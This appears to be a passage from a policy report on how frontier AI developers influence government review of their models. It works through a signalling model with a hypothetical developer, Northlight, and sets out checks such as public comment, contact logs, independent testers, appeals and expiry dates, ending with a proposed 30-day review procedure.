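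Suppose the right stringency for the test of Tern is a number m, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (no test) and 1 (the strictest test anyone would consider). Only Northlight knows m. The regulator wants to set the stringency at m, while Northlight would prefer m − 0.05. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the stringency chosen and the one it prefers.

If the regulator believed exact figures, Northlight would report a figure 0.05 too low. The regulator would learn to add 0.05, Northlight would go lower still, and soon exact figures would be uninformative. A vaguer message can stay credible because a false one would change the regulator's decision by a large amount, which might give Northlight a test even further from the one it wants.

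Say Northlight can report only that m is low, medium or high, and the regulator responds by choosing the midpoint of that range. Northlight will be honest only if it is indifferent between two neighbouring messages when m is exactly on the boundary between them. Call the boundary a, the bottom of the range below it l, and the top of the range above it u. Northlight's preferred stringency must then be halfway between the two midpoints:

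a − 0.05 = ½ [(l + a)/2 + (a + u)/2].

This simplifies to (a − l) − (u − a) = 0.2, so each range must be 0.2 wider than the one above it. If three ranges fill the scale, their widths are about 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, with boundaries at 0.533 and 0.867. The regulator would choose 0.267, 0.7 or 0.933. When m is 0.533, for example, Northlight wants 0.483, which is halfway between 0.267 and 0.7.

Four ranges do not fit, because they would need widths of at least 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. Northlight can therefore send at most three distinct credible messages. If it wanted the test to be 0.25 less strict, each range would have to be 1 wider than the one above it. That leaves no room for a second range, so Northlight's messages are uninformative when the gap is 0.25 or more.

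The ranges are narrowest at the strict end, so the regulator learns more when Northlight admits that Tern needs a very strict test than when it says a light one will do. The opposite would be true if Northlight wanted a stricter test than necessary because it would hurt a rival more than Northlight itself.

Biased advice is still useful to the regulator. With no information, the regulator would choose 0.5, and its root-mean-square error would be 0.289. Northlight's three messages reduce that to 0.126, but if the regulator let Northlight choose, the error would always be 0.05. In this model, then, the regulator does better by giving the company more power when their interests are this close. That conclusion depends on the regulator knowing that the gap is small. It also assumes that a test that is too lenient is no worse than one that is too strict, and all of Northlight's errors would be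 lenient.

Independent testing relaxes the assumption that the regulator cannot find out m for itself. If CAISI's tests showed that m was between 0.6 and 0.8, the regulator would choose 0.7, with a typical error of only 0.058 and no bias towards leniency. Northlight's unsupported claims about m would add no information, because the gap of 0.05 is a quarter of the remaining range.

Verification weakens the assumption that an adviser can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot falsify it. If the regulator knows that Northlight has run a test, it can assume the worst when Northlight refuses to show the result, so Northlight has a reason to show all but the worst results. This works only if the regulator knows about the test. The FAA could draw no conclusion from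 Boeing's silence about the pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond, because it did not know that Boeing had the result.

### The case for involving companies

*Regulatory capture and quality* argues against shutting the industry out. In its formal model, some of an industry's effort to influence an agency also produces useful information, and the industry tries harder when it has a chance of success. An agency that nobody could influence would therefore learn less, so complete immunity from capture is not generally best. Northlight, for instance, might lend engineers to improve a chemistry test if it expected officials to listen to them. A legislature could compel the company to hand over existing results but would find it much harder to make it contribute good ideas. The model does not establish how much influence is worth accepting in exchange for better information.

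Taking part also gives a company less control than critics sometimes assume. Helping to develop the June order did not protect Anthropic from the export control, and the European code kept reporting duties that the industry had tried to loosen. Companies also disagree with one another about what the rules should be.

Keeping AI developers out would not make the process neutral either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the health and education sectors. Those groups would have their own reasons to lobby a central AI regulator. Without developers, officials might hear mainly from people who would profit from overly strict rules.

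These are good arguments for listening to companies, but they don't justify doing it in private. Most of them apply equally when other people can read what the companies said.

### Influence without bad faith

Company experts can mislead officials while telling them what they sincerely believe. Carpenter and Moss discuss cultural capture, in which a regulator comes to share the industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Their definition counts this as capture only if companies set out to cause it at the public's expense, but the effect on a rule can be the same even if nobody intended it.

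The FAA and Boeing both assumed that pilots would respond to a failure within four seconds. Officials and AI developers may similarly come to assume that benchmarks can measure danger. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the metrics companies promote are often poor proxies for the harms they are meant to measure. Another interviewee said that turning a political question into a technical one can exclude groups with a stake in the answer. A release gate has to be technical to some extent, but people who can't run the tests themselves can still say which harms it should cover.

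Job moves between government and industry also spread assumptions. Wei and colleagues give the example of a senior aide who left the office of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The researchers' interviewees disagreed about how serious a problem such moves were in early 2024, but one expected whoever wrote the first AI rules to be in great demand. The hope of a job in the industry can influence an official even if she does no one a favour, because she may try to avoid a reputation for being unreasonable by the industry's standards.

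Companies also help pay for some technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. The experts may have shown that those proposals would not work, or they may have brought the industry's outlook with them. Outsiders, and perhaps the experts themselves, would find it hard to tell which.

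Rules can also favour large companies by copying what those companies already do. The former staffer thought some firms wanted to turn their own practices into law so that they could avoid new costs while competitors had to catch up. The safety frameworks in SB 53 and the risk reports in Anthropic's proposal both began as companies' own practices. Lawmakers may start with existing practices simply because everyone knows they are feasible. But companies chose those practices partly based on cost, so a law that adds nothing to them requires only as much safety as the companies had already decided to pay for.

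A large company's support for such a rule is therefore ambiguous. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar case from the textile industry, where big firms stopped asking for changes to cotton dust limits once they complied. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss replied that inertia or broad public support could explain the rule's survival equally well. Viscusi's explanation would be more convincing if the firms had fought a stricter limit they had not yet met. The equivalent evidence for AI is how a developer responds when a legislature proposes a test that its next model might fail.

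## Checks on rules written with the companies they govern

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a lenient rule came from private pressure or sincere advice, so a useful check has to work whatever the company's motives. It can let other people answer the company's arguments, or it can make a bad rule easier to notice and correct. American law already requires several such checks, but they may not apply to the White House framework because it is voluntary and partly classified.

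### Public comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. If Northlight asked for a lower pass mark on a chemistry test, toxicologists and rival developers could read the request and reply, and the agency would have to explain why if it agreed.

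Public comment is a good defence against companies privately persuading an agency on particular terms of a rule. It does less to stop them from setting the agenda, because an agency has usually settled the main design before it publishes a proposal. It also takes months, and large companies can submit far more evidence than a hospital can. A release gate could avoid some of the delay by taking comments on the testing procedure but letting testers update the secret tasks without a comment period.

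The framework may escape the Act for several reasons:

- Agencies can issue general statements of policy without taking comments, and officials could describe a voluntary framework as one.
- The Act exempts rules on military functions, which might cover a benchmark run by the NSA.
- The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency", so nobody can use the Act to challenge the order itself.
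- Courts review only final decisions with legal consequences, and whoever sues must show a concrete harm.

The need to show harm is a serious obstacle to lawsuits. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by states over the Trump administration's directives on postal ballots. The disputed sections bound no one outside the executive branch, according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). Section 3 of the AI order also instructs only officials.

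These defences have limits. The Treasury and the NSA are agencies, and federal courts have sometimes treated a document labelled guidance as a binding rule when officials applied it like one. A security firm that lost business because officials would not clear it as a trusted partner could also show a concrete harm, but it would first have to learn about the refusal and the rule behind it. Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify".

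### Balanced advisory groups and negotiated rules

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the President or an agency sets up or uses for advice, if they include outsiders. Such a group needs a public charter and members whose points of view are "fairly balanced". It must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers. These rules deal with agenda-setting better than public comment does, because a bank or a civil rights group can object before anyone has written a draft.

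Officials can weaken the check by picking friendly or inexperienced public members. They can also avoid the Act by asking companies for advice one at a time, since it applies only to advice from a group. A group covered by the Act can still close its meetings to discuss classified material, and the Homeland Security Secretary may exempt that department's committees from the Act entirely.

The working group of executives and officials that the White House considered in the spring would probably have had to comply with the Act, but the signed order created no such group. Whether the Act applied could still depend on whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft framework together or separately, which is not publicly known. A similar dispute arose over the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. The New Civil Rights Movement (2025) quoted the economist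 Sam Hammond, who argued that a president may take outside advice without creating a formal committee. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, replied that the project had to open its meetings and records.

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets an agency negotiate the text of a proposed rule with those it would affect, through a committee normally of no more than 25 people. The agency must announce the committee, list the interests it will represent and let people who think their interests are not represented apply for a seat. Members must agree unanimously unless they choose another standard, and the agency then takes public comments on the proposed rule.

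Hospitals, banks and open-source developers could join the laboratories in negotiating a release gate, and any of them could refuse to accept a weak pass mark. Northlight could also refuse a strict one, so the agency has to be ready to write the rule itself if the talks fail. This Act is the easiest one for the framework to avoid, because agencies may choose whether to use it.

### Records of contacts and limits on job moves

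The minutes of the drug-fee talks show that a government can record who proposed what without ending the negotiation. Keeping such records takes little administrative work. The White House budget office already publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders about the draft regulations it reviews.

A good record lets readers tell whether a change was a correction or a favour to the company. For the GPT-5.6 tests, a log could have shown what OpenAI's engineers told the testers, whether the testers then repeated a test and how the score changed. Companies might speak less freely if they knew competitors would read the log, but officials could black out trade secrets and delay publication until the model's release.

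The log would be useless if its entries were vague, and it would leave out some contacts. For example, an agency's log would not have included David Sacks's call to the President in May, which led to the shorter review.

Limits on job moves address the risk that an official will avoid offending a future employer. Federal criminal law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government for someone else about a specific case they worked on. A test of Tern would count as a specific case, but a general framework usually would not. An official who helped write the review could therefore join Northlight and lobby the government to change the review. If she had been a senior official, she would have to wait one or two years before lobbying, but she could advise Northlight behind the scenes in the meantime.

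Stricter limits would make recruitment harder for CAISI, which already cannot match the laboratories' pay. A paid break between jobs would be fairer than an unpaid ban. Paying a tester on $200,000 a year for six months would cost $100,000, or 1 per cent of CAISI's budget.

### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a system called tripartism, which would give outsiders a stronger role. A public-interest group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. The company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, which have different interests.

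Tripartism would give outside groups a seat in negotiations and the right to take companies to court. The patient groups in the drug-fee talks have much less power, since they have no seat in the negotiations. California gives outsiders even less power to enforce the law, because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Under tripartism, the watchdog group that in February accused OpenAI of breaking that law could have taken its claim to a judge.

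A company could still win over the group, or the group might oppose every release to please its donors. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role. Secrecy is harder to deal with in AI, because a group's representative could get a security clearance and read the NSA's benchmark but could not tell her members what was wrong with it. The group would also need money for technical staff, preferably from a source that neither the companies nor the officials could cut off.

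### Government capacity and guaranteed access to models

None of these participants can do much about a false technical claim without evidence of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress on the June order, warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who will pay for the new work.

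Two bills would make the government rely less on the companies' goodwill. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. Fortune (2026) reported that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, would instead put oversight in a civilian-led framework.

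The choice of agency would affect how much the public learns. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian office, but Hickok (2026) objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that its mission and culture depend on secrecy. A civilian agency could publish results more easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory for the Commerce Department that would measure and evaluate models.

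But civilian control does not guarantee publication. Hickok cites news that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. Even a well-funded tester can withhold results if its superiors want it to, so a law that guarantees access to models should also require the tester to publish specified results. The Congressional Research Service also warned that attackers would want the sensitive model details and threat data the government collected.

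### Testers the company does not choose

An outside assessor can supply evidence that neither the government nor the developer controls, but the choice of assessor matters. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative. This wording leaves a developer free to choose an assessor it expects to be lenient or not to use one at all.

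Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would take away part of that choice. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework. Developers could contribute their expertise, but the blueprint insists that "input is different from authorship". Examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Only the government could judge the second of these, whereas accredited private firms could eventually help with the first, in three phases:

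1. Government examiners do all the work, because no healthy market of independent firms exists yet.
2. For each kind of risk, government examiners and an accredited firm that the developer picks both examine it.
3. The developer picks one accredited firm and the government assigns another. Government examiners still do a share of the work themselves.

Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the firms. The plan would also cap the share of a firm's revenue that could come from any one developer, rotate the examiners and restrict job moves. If the firm that Northlight picked found Tern safe, but the assigned firm found that Tern could help a novice make a nerve agent, the disagreement would prompt a review. A firm that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

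The plan would be expensive. It covers five kinds of risk, so in the third phase a developer could face ten examinations in each cycle. Every covered developer would be spending at least $100 million a year on training, so it could probably afford them. The government would have more trouble because it would have to hire enough examiners for the first phase before any private firm could help.

The plan could also slow releases. If a developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or release would stop until they settled the dispute. The blueprint sets no deadline for settling it. A deadline for a ruling would protect developers from an examiner who took too long.

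The blueprint is more open than the White House framework, but it would still keep some information confidential. Developers would publish their own frameworks, as well as the test results for each model they released publicly. They would also report quarterly on how far AI had automated their own research, but only summaries on safety and oversight would be made public. Confidentiality protects valuable research plans, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator to notice a dangerous trend.

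The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller reform that would keep the June order. It objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models for the government. These centres take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

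An extra assessor would take time and money. The paper answers that the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This is a good answer on secrecy and set-up costs but a weaker one on speed, because an assessor that repeated every test could use up much of the 30 days. Repeating a sample of the tests would save time and still catch many mistakes.

The centres would be independent of Northlight but less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that such centres depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would choose who checked its own agency. A centre would have little reason to favour a developer but might hesitate to contradict its sponsor. Congress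 could reduce that problem by having a civilian department choose the centre.

The federation would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

### Written reasons and appeals

Written reasons make it harder for officials to favour one company or punish another, because a judge can compare the reasons with the evidence. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. When Anthropic sued, the government had to produce the record behind these actions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "[t]he record is slim". The judge found the actions "illegal and baseless", according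 to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

The case shows what an appeal can achieve, although it did not concern the review of a model. The ruling came six months after the first action, while a company whose model is waiting for release needs an answer in days. The company may also decide not to sue officials whose goodwill it will need for its next model.

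The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation has a faster procedure for emergencies. Named senior officials could halt a dangerous model at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force while the judge considered the request, up to a fixed limit.

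Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export control directive of 12 June, according to Protect Democracy. Under the blueprint, officials could have acted just as quickly, but they would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June and show a judge their unpublished evidence against Fable 5.

When officials approve a model too easily, appeals by developers don't protect outsiders such as hospitals. Outsiders would have some protection if they could file written objections and officials had to answer the serious ones, and this wouldn't let anyone block a release by suing.

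### Expiry dates and reviews after incidents

An expiry date makes supporters of a rule defend it again, which is useful when the people who wrote it knew less than they do now. The blueprint would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would first review each part. Nine years is a long time in AI, where the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. The regulator would update its standards more often, but a bad division of power between government and companies could last the full nine years.

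A shorter period before a law expires brings more frequent lobbying and a greater risk of a lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress has since extended it twice. When the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software flaws, an official acknowledged that without another renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". An expiry date also achieves little if legislators cannot examine the programme they are voting on. Protect Democracy argued that Congress could not judge the renewal properly without knowing how the clearinghouse worked.

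Some failures need a response before a renewal date. About six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed and what it planned to change. This was fast, but OpenAI also decided which outsiders could investigate.

A public body can examine the regulator's mistakes as well as the company's if its own position is secure. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, published a harsh report on a breach at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A review body for AI would need fixed terms for its members and a legal right to the companies' records.

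### The checks in each case

None of the cases has every check. The drug-fee talks have the most on the writing of the terms, and the White House framework has the fewest:

| Case | Main checks | Missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Government tests, when a company agrees | Public comment, balanced drafting, published contacts, reasons, appeal |
| September commitments | Promised audits and board committees | Auditors the company does not choose, enforcement |
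| EU code of practice | Three public drafts, power to demand information and test models | Comment on the final changes, equal access to the drafters |
| California's SB 53 | Public hearings, incident reports, protection for safety staff | Outside audits, routine inspection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, an office that can write rules | Outside audits |
| FINRA | Public majority on the board, SEC supervision, appeals | Comment before minor rules take effect, security of the public majority |
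| Aircraft certification | Crash investigations and, since 2020, regulator approval of delegates | Enough government specialists, a seat for passengers |
| Drug review fees | Public minutes, comment, consultations, five-year expiry | A seat for patients in the talks |

### A redesigned 30-day review

Officials could add most of these checks to the American review without revealing the benchmark. They would first publish a short procedure that names the testers and the decision-maker, sets the deadlines, and gives NIST's criteria for trusted partners. The test tasks and the threshold would stay in a classified annex. Anyone could comment on the procedure, and officials would publish the changes developers asked for.

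Three offices would share the work. The NSA would write the benchmark and set the threshold, CAISI would run the tests, and the National Cyber Director, whom the Senate confirms, would sign the decision. Suppose Northlight wants to give Tern to trusted partners on 1 July:

1. On 1 June, Northlight gives CAISI two versions of Tern, one with safeguards and one without, together with its internal test results. CAISI starts a log of its contacts with the company.
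2. By 5 June, CAISI runs the classified benchmark and tells Northlight whether Tern is a covered frontier model. If it isn't, the review ends.
3. By 18 June, CAISI finishes its other tests. A research centre that Northlight did not choose repeats a sample of them.
4. By 23 June, Northlight's cleared staff read the findings and reply in writing.
5. On 25 June, the National Cyber Director either raises no objection, asks for specific safeguards or advises a delay, and gives written reasons.
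6. By 30 June, if Northlight appeals, cleared experts from agencies that took no part in the review give their answer.

When Tern went on general sale, officials would publish a one-page notice. They might report that Tern had passed the threshold, that CAISI had tested its hacking ability for two weeks, and that Northlight had made the one change the Director requested. If CAISI had not finished in time, officials would mark the notice "incomplete". Northlight could still sell Tern, but it could not tell customers that the model had passed. This would reduce the pressure on testers to approve a model just before a deadline.

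If officials wanted Northlight to withhold Tern from the public after 1 July, as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6, they would have to ask in writing and name any legal power they were relying on. The procedure would lapse after two years unless officials reissued it with a new round of comments. If Tern later caused a serious incident, investigators who had taken no part in the review would publish an account of what the reviewers had missed.

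Publishing outcomes would reveal a little about the threshold. If Tern completed 60 per cent of a public hacking test and crossed the threshold, while a rival that completed 50 per cent did not, developers could guess roughly where the threshold was. Officials could publish notices only for covered models, but a missing notice could then mean either that a model fell below the threshold or that its developer had never submitted it. A reasonable compromise would be to wait six months before publishing the results for models below the threshold, since the NSA could update its tasks in the meantime.

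The cost depends mainly on staff. If CAISI reviewed 20 models a year and each needed ten people for 21 working days, the work would take 4,200 person-days, or about 19 full-time testers. At $200,000 each, they would cost $3.8 million a year, more than a third of CAISI's budget. At the $1 million that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, they would cost almost twice the whole budget, not counting computers.

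The President could make most of these changes by amending the June order. More money for CAISI and compulsory access to models would require Congress to act. Until then, a developer that disliked the published procedure could still refuse to submit its model.
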